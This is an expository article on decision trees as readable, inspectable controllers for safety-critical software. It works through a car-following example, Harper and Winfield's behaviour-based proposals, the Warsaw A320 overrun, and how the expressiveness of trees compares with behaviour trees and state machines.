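# Decision trees as an inspectable form for safety-critical control software

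## Control software, decision trees and safety assessment

A controller is the rule or program that maps the measured state of a machine to an action, such as braking a car or switching on a heater. One way to write that rule is as a decision tree, a branching sequence of yes/no tests on the measurements that ends in an action. A person can trace every decision in the tree by hand, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed decision trees for software whose mistakes can hurt people. Harper and Winfield (1994), in *A behaviour-based approach to the design of safety-critical systems*, proposed them as a way to assess software directly for safety.

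### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the program selects an action, the brakes or motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. The state is the list of measured quantities the program uses to choose an action. For a car following another, two numbers are enough: the gap *d* in metres and the closing speed *c* in metres per second, which is the speed of the following car minus the speed of the car ahead.

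Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, study the same cycle and call the controller a policy. If π stands for the controller and *f* for the way the machine and its surroundings respond, one turn of the loop is

*s*(t+1) = *f*( *s*(t), π(*s*(t)) ),

where *s*(t) is the state at step t. In *VESPA* (2026), a method for verifying and adapting tree controllers, *f* is deterministic, so that a state and an action fix the next state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the more general form, in which a state and an action fix only the probabilities of the next state.

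The controller π and everything it acts on and then measures form the closed loop. An input-output requirement, such as "brake whenever the gap is under 10 metres", constrains only the action π chooses in given states, so the controller's text is enough to determine whether it holds. Closed-loop safety means that no run of the loop from the permitted starting states reaches a hazardous state. "The car never hits the one in front" is a requirement of this kind, and proving it also takes some knowledge of *f*. Such proofs often rely on an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside.

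### What an assessor has to judge

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that could cause harm. Under the standard, software is safety-critical if it does at least one of five things: (1) causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, (2) controls or mitigates one, (3) runs safety-critical functions, (4) limits the damage after a hazardous event, or (5) detects, reports and corrects a potentially hazardous state. The standard covers only NASA's own projects, but a car-following controller would meet at least two of these criteria because its commands can cause or prevent a collision.

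Software does not wear out like a brake pipe, whose failure rate engineers can estimate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs risk assessment for changes to railways, defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs or conditions. A wrong rule in a controller causes failures of this type, because every machine running the program takes the wrong action whenever its inputs trigger the rule.

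The same regulation treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so the assessor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even if an accident is still possible. The regulation calls the assessor an assessment body, meaning an independent and competent person or organisation that judges, on evidence, whether a system is suited to fulfil its safety requirements. The European Union's railway agency, ERA (2022), describes a strict form of independence, in which the body is separate from the design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of the system under assessment.

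Such an assessor must thoroughly understand the change from the documents that its proposer supplies. The assessor also examines how the developers managed safety and quality during design and implementation, and whether they followed their procedures in practice. A readable controller mainly helps the assessor understand the change. It does not show whether the developers looked for the right hazards. NASA distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product reflects its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it fulfils its intended use. For example, a heating controller that keeps a hospital ward at 12 degrees, as its specification requires, would pass verification but fail validation.

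### The decision tree, formally

The definition of a decision tree used from here on comes from *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a tool that converts existing controllers into trees. A decision tree over a set of states *X* and a set of actions *U* is a triple (*T*, λ, ρ). *T* is a finite binary tree in which every node has either two children or none. Nodes with no children are leaves, and λ assigns each leaf an action from *U*. Nodes with two children are inner nodes, and ρ assigns each inner node a predicate, a test that is either true or false of any given state.

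To find the action for a state, one starts at the top node (the root) and evaluates its predicate. If it is true of the state, one moves to the left child, otherwise to the right child, and repeats this until reaching a leaf. In an example from *dtControl*, a building has ten rooms and heaters in two of them, and a state is a list of the ten room temperatures. The tree has three inner nodes and four leaves. The root tests whether the second room is below 20.625 degrees. If that room is at 20.2 degrees, the path goes left, then through another test to a leaf that switches on both heaters.

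The leaf region of a leaf is the set of all states whose path ends there. At each inner node, a state either satisfies the predicate or fails it, so it leaves by exactly one branch and eventually reaches exactly one leaf. The leaf regions therefore cover every state without overlapping. *VESPA* describes a tree with *L* leaves as dividing the state space into *L* regions. A region can be empty, for example if one node tests whether the gap is under 10 metres and the next node on the "yes" branch tests whether it is over 20 metres. Full coverage guarantees only that every state has an action, which may be the wrong one.

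The shape of the regions depends on the predicates. An axis-parallel predicate compares one variable with a constant, as in "*d* is under 10". If all predicates are axis-parallel, every leaf region is a box (a rectangle when the state has two variables), which may be unbounded in some directions. An oblique predicate compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in "*d* − 2*c* is under 10", and cuts the state space along a slanted line or plane. One oblique predicate can replace many axis-parallel ones, but the reader then has to interpret a sum of unlike quantities.

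A leaf may also hold a set of allowed actions instead of a single one. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) defines a controller as a map from each state to a non-empty set of actions, and calls it permissive. One of the paper's examples is a small cruise-control tree that takes the speeds of two cars and the distance between them and shows whether the controller permits decelerating, staying in neutral, accelerating, or several of these. The tool writes its trees as C code made up only of nested if-else statements, ready to run on a small embedded computer.

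Two other diagrams in engineering and management have similar names. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the component failures that could produce it. Safety engineers draw it to analyse a system, and no machine runs it. In decision analysis, a decision tree shows a person's options, the chance events that may follow each one, and the associated probabilities and payoffs, so that an analyst can compute which option has the best expected result. The branches of a control tree stand for answers to tests on measurements, without probabilities or payoffs, and the computer works through the tree again each time it has to act.

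### A car that follows another car

A small controller for the following car needs three constants. If the gap *d* is under 10 metres, the car brakes. Otherwise the closing speed *c* matters. If *c* is over 5 m/s, the car brakes when *d* is under 40 metres and coasts when it is not; if *c* is 5 m/s or less, the car accelerates. As code:

```
if d < 10:
    brake
else if c > 5:
    if d < 40:
        brake
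    else:
        coast
else:
    accelerate
```

The tree has three inner nodes and four leaves, the same size as the heating tree above. Every predicate is axis-parallel, so the leaf regions are boxes in the plane of *d* and *c*:

| Leaf | Gap *d* (m) | Closing speed *c* (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 10 | any | brake |
| 2 | 10 or more, under 40 | over 5 | brake |
| 3 | 40 or more | over 5 | coast |
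| 4 | 10 or more | 5 or less | accelerate |

Programmers often make mistakes in edge cases, so these need care. A state with *d* exactly 40 and *c* exactly 5 belongs to leaf 4, because 5 is not over 5. A negative *c* means the gap is growing, and such a state also belongs to leaf 4 unless the gap is below 10 metres.

The tree fixes the actions; the physics has to come from elsewhere. Braking cuts *c* by 4 m/s every second, and coasting leaves *c* unchanged. (Both figures suppose that the car ahead keeps a steady speed.) To bring *c* down to zero therefore takes *c*/4 seconds. Since *c* falls evenly from its starting value to nothing, its average over that time is *c*/2, and the gap shrinks by

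(*c*/2) × (*c*/4) = *c*²/8 metres.

At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the braking lasts two seconds and uses up 8 metres. At 12 m/s, it lasts three seconds and uses up 18 metres. The distance grows with the square of the closing speed, so doubling the speed requires four times the gap.

One turn of the loop shows how the two parts interact. Suppose the sensors report *d* = 25 and *c* = 8. The gap is not under 10, the closing speed is over 5, and the gap is under 40, so the car brakes. If the next measurement comes a second later, *c* has dropped to 4 and the gap has shrunk by 6 metres, to 19. The state is now in leaf 4, so the same tree makes the car accelerate.

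### Trees that run and trees that explain

The car-following tree is the running software, so anyone who reads it reads what the car's computer will execute. In other cases, a neural network controls the machine, and researchers draw a tree that only approximates the network to give people something to inspect. The two kinds of tree can be identical on paper, but a safety assessment depends almost entirely on which kind is being assessed.

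Decision trees are often used to explain other policies. Of the reinforcement learning works that Saulières reviews, ten learn a policy that is itself a decision tree, and seventeen fit a surrogate tree, an interpretable stand-in for an opaque policy. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021), for instance, describes a method for building surrogate trees for policies such as neural networks. The user can limit the tree's size and set targets for how closely it matches the original policy. Surrogate trees are usually made by distillation, which involves recording what the network does in many states and training the tree to imitate it.

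How a tree was produced does not determine its role, however. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) also extracts a tree from a neural policy, which is why Saulières counts it among the surrogates, but the tree is then deployed as the policy, and the verification applies to the tree. The network's faults matter only to the extent that the tree reproduces them.

A tree that only explains another model can fall short on fidelity, the degree to which it gives the same action as the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes complete fidelity, over the whole input space, from empirical fidelity, on a finite set of points. Distillation usually provides only empirical fidelity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes uses call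 for models that are interpretable from the start. According to Colyer (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, her reason is that an explanation of a black box cannot match it perfectly and so must be wrong somewhere.

A decision tree distilled from a neural network can agree with it on most individual states and still perform differently in a closed loop. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to reconnect lines and equipment in a simulated grid of 14 substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. On test states, the tree chose the network's preferred action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. In a closed loop, however, a single different action leads to a different next state, and the two runs can diverge from there.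 Over 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks each, the network kept the grid running to the end in 37 and the tree in 59.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also found that the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mostly on which equipment was connected to which busbar. They wanted a tree that could replace the network, and their results are encouraging for that purpose, though in one episode the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its loading limit. But using the tree to audit the network would have given a wrong account of what drives the network and a wrong estimate of how often it fails. The gap between the two may be wider than necessary, because the network was only partly trained and the tree learned from actions sampled at random from the network's probabilities. A better-trained network might be easier to imitate.

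A supplier can also exploit the gap on purpose. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that lends to elves who earn more than 10 coins but never to ogres, and a regulator who asks for a surrogate tree of limited depth. The standard learning algorithm puts at the top the question that leaves the resulting groups least mixed, as measured by Gini impurity, which is zero when every group is uniform. In a sample of six elves and four ogres, where half of each species has a high salary, splitting by salary gives an impurity of 0.24 and splitting by species gives 0.30, so the tree starts with salary. Wilhelm and Zweig prove, for a simple setting, that a bank free to choose the sample can push the species question as far down as it likes, including below the depth the regulator sees. Their example concerns credit, but a supplier who picks the states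 from which a controller's explanatory tree is learned has much the same freedom. A rule that applies only in rare, dangerous states could also drop out of a shallow tree without any intent to deceive.

The warning does not apply if the tree is exactly equivalent to the original. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents a procedure that converts any neural controller that picks the highest-scoring of several discrete actions into an equivalent soft decision tree, a variant whose inner nodes weigh their branches by probabilities. A proof about such a tree also holds for the network. Formal verification ran 21 times faster on the tree than on the network in one standard test problem, driving a car up a hill, and twice as fast in another, balancing a pole on a cart. The tree may still be hard for a person to read, because exact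 equivalence does not limit its size or the complexity of its tests.

An assessor also cannot always check equivalence afterwards. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that one can compile an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, into a single tree with identical behaviour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that they also showed that deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. An assessor who receives a tree that is claimed to be exact will therefore want to see the procedure that produced it.

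## The argument for inspecting control logic directly

In 1994, Harper and Winfield proposed using decision trees to build safety-critical systems, rather than to explain a separate control program. Harper worked for British Aerospace Airbus in Bristol at the time. They presented the idea in London at a colloquium on knowledge-based systems, where other topics included expert systems and the verification of knowledge bases (IEE, 1994).

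Harper and Winfield start from the systematic failures described above and call the underlying fault a design error. They conclude that traditional methods of safety analysis do not suit software, because those methods mostly deal with parts that fail at random. They also conclude that testing does not help, because demonstrating the required reliability would take far more than 10⁹ hours. Their remedy combines decision trees with behaviour-based architectures, and they claim only that the approach "shows promise".

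The step from those premises to a decision tree has to be partly reconstructed. If neither failure statistics nor testing can rule out a design error, someone has to look for it in the design, which is feasible only if the program is written in a form that shows what it will do in every situation. A decision tree does this because its finitely many leaves cover every state. An ordinary program can scatter the same information over loops, shared variables and interrupts. On this reading, the tree's merit is that an assessor can finish inspecting it, even if it doesn't make the machine perform any better.

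The premise that software does not fail at random is slightly overstated. Suppose a programmer mistypes the first test of the car-following tree as "*d* under 1" instead of "*d* under 10". The car then accelerates when it should brake, but only when the gap is between 1 and 10 metres and the closing speed is 5 m/s or less. The program responds to such a state the same way every time, but the state arises irregularly in traffic, so the fault has a failure rate on the road. A test could in principle estimate that rate, so the argument against testing rests on how long the test would take.

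### A billion hours without a failure

The figure of 10⁹ hours comes from civil aviation. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, an essay he wrote in 2000, traces it to advisory material from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and failures of on-board systems caused about a tenth of these. The authorities assumed that a new aircraft type has about a hundred possible system failures that could each cause an accident. To be no more dangerous than existing aircraft, the new type must keep the probability of each such failure below

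(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate 10⁹ hours, and doing so without a failure would still be weak evidence that the software meets the requirement. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). A system that averages one failure per 10⁹ hours, and so just misses the requirement, has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, of completing a 10⁹-hour test without a failure. Reducing that probability to 5% requires a test of 3 × 10⁹ hours, with no change to the software during that time. This would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, or a fleet of a thousand more than three centuries.

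The argument is weaker for machines that are allowed to fail more often. If a machine may fail once in 10,000 hours, the same formula requires 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten test rigs running around the clock would complete in about four months. Testing is feasible for such machines, and inspection is a useful supplement to it.

Inspecting a tree can completely rule out particular errors, although it too cannot show that the tree fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. Anyone who reads the first line of the car-following tree knows that the program brakes at every gap under 10 metres, including gaps that no test produced. This knowledge is stronger than a statistic, but it covers only the requirements that someone thought to check.

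By 2000 Harper had also come to doubt that the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to intelligent control. The calculation counts only failures inside the aircraft's systems and assumes that pilots handle everything that happens between the aircraft and the outside world. It leaves out the other 90% of accidents, which have causes such as human error and severe weather. A controller that makes the pilot's decisions can cause accidents that previously only a pilot could have caused. He regarded it as an open question whether anyone could claim the same figure for such a system.

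### Why the tree came with layers

A real vehicle must do more than keep its distance, and a single tree for all its tasks soon becomes too large to read. Suppose there are three tasks, and each needs a tree with four leaves. Three separate trees have 12 leaves in total, while a single tree that distinguishes every combination has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This is a likely reason Harper and Winfield paired decision trees with behaviour-based architectures, which divide a controller by task, although this explanation too is a reconstruction.

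The best-known architecture of this type is the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1986. Each behaviour module handles one task from sensor reading to motor command. All modules run at the same time, receive the same sensor signals, and do not need to send each other messages. Their priorities are fixed, so if two modules command the same motor, the higher-priority module's signal replaces the other's. A higher-priority module sends no commands while the lower ones are already doing what its task requires.

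Earlier robots built a single symbolic model of their surroundings and planned every action from it. Harper describes how these robots misclassified objects when shadows changed the objects' apparent shape. He compares this with a demonstration of automated cars at which, according to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a car suddenly turned left on a straight road after its vision system encountered a shadow about four inches wide. The safety driver had to grab the wheel. Harper suspected that the car could not update its model of the road fast enough, but he did not know how its software was built. His best example of the layered alternative was a robot by Jonathan Connell at MIT, which collected empty soda cans in an office while people walked in and out. This is some evidence that layered modules are robust, but it shows very little about whether they are safe.

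Two features matter more to an assessor. Modules that exchange no messages need no synchronisation, which removes much of what makes conventional computer systems complex. Harper considered this one of the main attractions for safety-critical work. The simplest modules also have no memory and always give the same response to the same stimulus, and a decision tree can express exactly that kind of function. (Behaviour trees, despite the name, are a separate notation for organising a machine's tasks.)

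The car-following controller can be split in this way. One module keeps the distance and has the higher priority:

```
if d < 10:
    brake
else if c > 5 and d < 40:
    brake
else:
    no output
```

The other module cruises:

```
if c > 5:
    coast
else:
    accelerate
```

Together the modules choose the same action as the original tree in every state. An assessor who wants to know whether the car brakes at every gap under 10 metres can now ignore the cruising module, as long as nothing else can override the distance module.

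The drawback is that reading each module separately does not show how the two behave together. Both rules look sensible on their own, but in the earlier run from a gap of 25 metres, the distance module brakes for a second and then stops issuing commands, and the cruising module accelerates.

In *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* (2006), Harper and Winfield addressed the problem that a higher module can push the machine into states that the lower one was not designed for. They added protection modules that step in when the machine approaches the limits of a lower module's valid region. They also proposed giving the highest priority to the modules that act least often. If a module that is active half the time overrides one that is active an eighth of the time, the lower module loses half of its activity on average. With the priorities reversed, the lower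 module loses only an eighth.

### From trees to tables and proofs

Harper was cautious about using any of this in products. He advised engineers who had to put artificial intelligence into a safety-critical system in 2000 to try first to design it out, then to isolate it behind conventional safeguards, and to withdraw from the project if neither was possible. He thought behaviour-based designs might be ten years away from industrial use.

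By 2006 the proposal no longer included the decision tree but kept its purpose. Harper and Winfield compared seven behaviour-based architectures by how well they would support a safety analysis. They preferred architectures that are "causally reversible", meaning that an analyst can trace a wrong motor command back to its specific cause. They also wanted modules that stop a fault from spreading, and a design simple enough to run without symbolic reasoning. They chose Connell's version of subsumption.

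Each module in this design is, wherever possible, a table that assigns an action to each cell of a grid of states, much like the decision tables engineers use elsewhere. Such a table needs no memory, so it could run on a simple logic array instead of a microprocessor. In their conference paper *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, Harper and Winfield (2006) argue that the reduced complexity allows a deeper analysis of failures, though they had not yet built the hardware.

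The larger change was that they no longer relied on inspection alone. A table shows which action the controller selects, but they also wanted to prove where a sequence of such actions leads, so they used Lyapunov stability theory. The method is to find a function *V* of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else around it, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If *V* decreases along every run, the machine settles at the goal.

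A machine with momentum may first move away from its goal, however, so *V* rises before it falls. Harper and Winfield extended the theory to allow this, on condition that the rise slows down quickly enough. If *V* starts at *V*₀ and rises at a rate of at most *a*, and this rate drops by at least *b* every second, then *V* never exceeds

*V*₀ + *a*²/(2*b*).

With *a* = *c* and *b* = 4, the second term is *c*²/8, the braking distance of the following car.

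To design a module, they take a model of the machine, lay a grid over the states around the goal, and calculate which action bends *V* downwards most strongly at each grid point. They enter that action in the table for the whole cell around the point. They concede that this step is itself an inductive inference from finitely many points to all states, and that "stability is not strictly proven by this procedure". They still expect stability for machines whose motion varies smoothly. A bound on how much *V*'s behaviour can change within a cell would turn that expectation into a proof.

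Harper and Winfield's experiment is also limited because it tested only liveness, the property that a system achieves its purpose, and not safety, the property that it avoids every known hazard. They acknowledge this, and insist that evidence for one is no evidence for the other. They simulated an aircraft whose controller had to reach straight and level flight at 67 metres per second. From a range of starting positions, the aircraft's attitude converged on a small region around the goal and stayed there. This result falls slightly short of their own definition of liveness, which requires the system to settle at the goal itself. The simulation also assumed that the control surfaces responded instantly.

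They also planned to address safety by treating a hazard as a point that the machine moves away from. This is not enough, since a car that hits another and bounces off also moves away from it. They still hoped to prove a theorem guaranteeing that the machine never comes closer to the hazard than a known distance. Without such a theorem for this architecture, an assessor would have a readable controller and good reasons to think that it reaches its goal, but no proof that it avoids accidents on the way.

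### Does the objection to induction apply to trees?

Harper and Winfield excluded components produced by genetic algorithms and similar learning methods because "inductive inference is not logically sound". Harper's 2004 doctoral thesis, *A Rational Methodology for Designing Behaviour Based Systems for Safety Related Applications*, gives two reasons. A designer who arrives at a system by trial and observation can only validate it statistically, by testing, which is impractical at the required reliability. Induction is also inconclusive, so designers cannot be certain what properties the resulting system has.

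This objection does not apply to a tree written by an engineer, but most decision trees today are learned from data, a procedure usually called tree induction. Suppose the car-following tree is learned from recordings of good drivers, and no recording contains a gap between 8 and 12 metres. Every threshold in that range fits the data equally well. The algorithm may choose 10, the midpoint, but the recordings give no evidence that 10 metres is a safe distance. A high score on more recordings of the same kind would not establish that either. So the objection applies to the claim that a tree is safe because it was learned from safe examples.

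It does not apply to the finished tree. Once the algorithm has stopped, an engineer can read the threshold and work out whether it is adequate. At a closing speed of 5 m/s the car needs 25/8, or about 3.1 metres, to match the speed of the car ahead, so 10 metres leaves a margin if that car keeps a steady speed. This calculation is a deduction, so it is valid however the threshold was chosen. Harper's first reason depends on testing being the only way to validate a learned component, which is plausible for an opaque network but false for a tree with four leaves. His second reason concerns how the designer reached the tree, not a proof that comes afterwards. In *Dr. Chris Harper*, a project page from his time as a research student, Harper makes the milder demand that safety-critical systems should not rely "purely" on machine learning.

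This reply has limits. An engineer who writes "10 metres" can usually explain the choice, and an assessor can examine the explanation along with the number. A learned threshold comes with no explanation, so the assessor has to construct a justification for every node, and again after each retraining. The deduction also holds only if its premises are true. The figure of 3.1 metres assumes that the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s every second, which only measurements can establish.

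Harper had made the second point himself in 2000, following Karl Popper. A proof that a program matches its specification holds permanently for that version of the program, but a theory of how the machine behaves stands only until a test refutes it, and he thought it a mistake to demand logical proof of such a theory. If he was right, the case for banning learned components outright is weaker, because even a controller designed entirely by deduction depends on a physical model that someone inferred from observations.

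In a 2019 journal article, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on learned models that people can read, rather than on explanations of black boxes. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and she disputes the common belief that a readable model has to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful quantities. Gap and closing speed are such quantities, so her argument suits a controller like the car's. But her applications are in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, where a model judges one case at a time. A controller's decision determines the next state it has to deal with, so two controllers that are equally accurate on single decisions may not be equally safe on the road. Her argument is a good reason to try a readable model first for control, but experiments are needed to show whether that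 model is good enough.

### The overrun at Warsaw

Harper himself supplied a difficult case for anyone who hopes to establish safety by checking decisions. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in severe weather and ran off the end of the runway. It went over an earth bank and burned, according to University of Bielefeld researchers who analysed the accident. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records two deaths among the 70 people on board.

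According to Harper, the control logic kept the wheel brakes and ground spoilers (wing panels that slow the aircraft after touchdown) from activating until sensors showed that the aircraft's weight rested properly on its wheels. The aircraft came in fast and banked, with its wings still producing lift and its weight unevenly distributed. By the time the brakes and spoilers activated, too little runway remained.

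Harper argues that the logic was right, because braking with the weight on one side can swing an aircraft off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as dangerous as running off the end. As long as the brakes are off, he adds, the pilots may still be able to take off again. He thinks the main cause was that air traffic control gave the pilots wrong information about the wind. He relied on material on the Internet and his memory of press reports, and he invited corrections, so his view of the cause should not be taken as the investigators' conclusion.

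*Accident Details*, a short summary of the crash, supports the core of Harper's account. The left landing gear was not compressed enough for the computer to register a landing, and the crew did not know that the wind had changed direction. The summary also mentions that the runway drained poorly, which the crew did not know and Harper leaves out.

His conclusion that the design had no flaw is harder to accept. The designers wanted to know whether the aircraft had landed, but the logic tested whether the wheels carried enough weight. At Warsaw the aircraft was rolling along the runway while the test was still negative. As Harper describes it, the rule also did not depend on how much runway was left. If the logic had been written as a tree, an assessor could have seen a leaf that withholds braking and asked which landings would reach it. To answer that, the assessor would also need to know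 about winds, wet runways and the relative danger of leaving a runway at the side or at the end.

These doubts do not undermine Harper's more general point that a controller can keep a machine safe only if outside disturbances stay within some bound. Suppose another car cuts in 12 metres ahead of the following car while the closing speed is 12 m/s. The tree selects "brake", the best of its three actions, but braking from that speed takes 18 metres, so the cars collide.

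Harper suggested that such events may set a minimum risk that no controller can go below, and that reducing the controller's own failures to less than about a tenth of that minimum may not be worthwhile. For example, if unavoidable cut-ins caused one collision in 10⁷ hours, a controller that failed once in 10⁸ hours would be good enough, and requiring one failure in 10⁹ hours would add almost no safety. Applying the rule would require measuring how often disturbances of each size occur, which Harper listed as future research.

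## What a decision tree can and cannot express

A readable tree helps an assessor only if the rule the machine needs fits into one. Some rules do not fit because they depend on earlier events. Others need thousands of leaves, or tests that few people can interpret. Each of these limits has a remedy, but most remedies make the tree harder to inspect.

### Rules that depend on the past

A plain decision tree computes the action from the present state alone, so the same state always produces the same action. In the earlier run, the car brakes for a second, reaches *d* = 19 and *c* = 4, and then accelerates. An engineer might want to prevent this with the rule "once the car has started braking, keep braking until the closing speed is zero". No tree over *d* and *c* can express that rule, because the rule depends on whether the car has already braked. A car that has been closing at 4 m/s all along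 can reach the same state without braking, and the rule would let it accelerate. Rules that contain "after" or "for three seconds" have the same problem.

The remedy is to store the missing fact in a variable that the tree can test. Let *m* be 1 while the car is completing a braking manoeuvre and 0 otherwise. Each leaf then sets both the action and the next value of *m*:

```
if d < 10:
    brake, m = 1
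else if m == 1:
    if c > 0:
        brake, m = 1
    else:
        accelerate, m = 0
else if c > 5:
    if d < 40:
        brake, m = 1
    else:
        coast, m = 0
else:
    accelerate, m = 0
```

From *d* = 25, *c* = 8 and *m* = 0, the car brakes and *m* becomes 1. A second later, at *d* = 19 and *c* = 4, it is still in braking mode, so it brakes for another second and the gap shrinks by 2 more metres. It accelerates only when the closing speed has reached zero, at a gap of 17 metres.

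The new program has only six leaves, but the measurements no longer determine the action. At *d* = 19 and *c* = 4, the car's action also depends on the value of *m*, which depends on the car's history. The tree is now part of a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of finitely many modes and moves between them in response to its inputs. An assessor has to check which sequences of modes can occur, as well as each leaf. Timers make this harder, because at ten measurements a second, "brake for three seconds" needs a counter with 31 possible values.

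Alternatively, the designer can add past measurements to the state. *Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023) gives the example of watering plants according to the rainfall of the last three days. If the state lists all three amounts, a plain tree is enough. This avoids a hidden mode, but the state grows quickly. Storing three seconds of gaps and closing speeds, measured ten times a second, adds 60 numbers. A fixed window also cannot cover an event that may have happened at any time in the past.

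Many tasks need no memory. Ashok and colleagues point out that memoryless controllers are optimal for goals such as reaching a target. This holds when the state includes everything that affects what happens next, but the pair (*d*, *c*) leaves out whether the car ahead is braking. A controller could infer this from how *c* has changed since the last measurement, but it would have to store that measurement.

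### Behaviour trees and state machines

Robot programmers often use a behaviour tree to switch between tasks. Its leaves are conditions and actions, which the program works through from left to right at every time step. Each leaf returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A fallback node also runs its children in order, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. For the car, a fallback node could start with the sequence "gap under 10 metres, then brake", continue with a similar sequence for high closing speeds, and end with "accelerate".

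In *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024) used this notation for software that supervises a self-driving Renault Mégane. They converted the fault trees from the car's hazard analysis into monitors that run while it drives. When a monitor detects a hazard, the supervisor switches the car to a safer mode, such as an immediate stop or continued driving with restrictions.

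Behaviour trees look more powerful than decision trees, but the difference disappears if neither has memory. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, treat a controller as a function *f* from the whole sequence of inputs so far to an action. They call a controller reactive if only the latest input matters, so that

*f*(*x*₀, …, *x*ₙ) = *r*(*x*ₙ)

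for some function *r*. They assume finitely many yes/no inputs and prove that decision trees, behaviour trees and teleo-reactive programs (ordered lists of condition-action rules) can each express every reactive controller and nothing else. State machines can express strictly more. A machine that switches once from one action to another and stays there is already beyond the other three.

If all four may read and write an extra variable, they become equally expressive. In the proof, the variable holds the state machine's current state, and the tree tests it at the top and has a branch for each state, much as the car's program does with *m*. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren had shown earlier that behaviour trees generalise both decision trees and state machines. Biggar and colleagues point out that this result allows such extra variables, and that under the same assumption decision trees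 and state machines also generalise behaviour trees. Replacing a decision tree with a behaviour tree therefore does not by itself add memory.

The hierarchy does not include the subsumption architecture, which in its simplest form consists of memoryless modules with fixed priorities. These modules are equivalent to a list of condition-action rules ordered from highest priority to lowest, so they can express exactly what a decision tree can. For example, the car's two modules are equivalent to its original tree. Modules that keep their own timers or modes belong in the same class as state machines.

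Two notations can be equally expressive without being equally readable. Biggar and colleagues call a notation readable if its visual structure corresponds closely to the behaviour it produces, and they argue that extra variables destroy this correspondence. In a behaviour tree that imitates a state machine, the order of the branches means nothing, and a reader cannot tell from a single branch what can happen next. They compare this with a 1966 theorem that any program can be rewritten without jumps if extra variables are allowed. The computer scientist Donald Knuth objected that such a rewriting loses the program's structure.

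Some behaviour trees have nodes that record which children have already succeeded. Biggar and colleagues prove that these nodes add some expressive power, though less than a full state machine has. They suggest that drawing the state machine separately and giving each mode its own tree may be more readable. The car's state machine would have two modes, one for normal driving, which uses the original four-leaf tree, and one for completing a braking manoeuvre, which uses a three-leaf tree. They support this advice with examples rather than tests with readers, but it suits an assessor, who can check each small tree as before and then the few transitions between them.

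### Boundaries that curve

Biggar and colleagues take the yes/no conditions as given. When the measurements are numbers, someone has to choose the conditions, and a poor choice can make the tree very large. The following car needs *c*²/8 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so the boundary between "can still wait" and "must brake" is the curve *d* = *c*²/8. An axis-parallel tree can only approximate this curve in steps.

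Suppose closing speeds range from 0 to 20 m/s and the tree divides them into four equal bands. Each band has one threshold for the gap, which must be large enough for the fastest speed in the band. In the band from 15 to 20 m/s, the threshold is 20²/8 = 50 metres. A car closing at just over 15 m/s needs only 28.1 metres, so it brakes up to 21.9 metres too early. With twenty bands, the worst case is the band from 19 to 20 m/s, where the car brakes up to

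(20² − 19²)/8 ≈ 4.9 metres

too early. Each band needs two leaves, one for braking and one for waiting, so the improvement takes the tree from 8 leaves to 40.

Unequal bands are more accurate. If the bands end at 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20 m/s, the thresholds are 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 metres, and the car never brakes more than 12.5 metres too early. No other four bands can improve on this, because the thresholds have to rise 50 metres in four steps. In general, the largest error with *n* bands is at least 50/*n* metres, so an accuracy of one metre requires 50 bands and 100 leaves.

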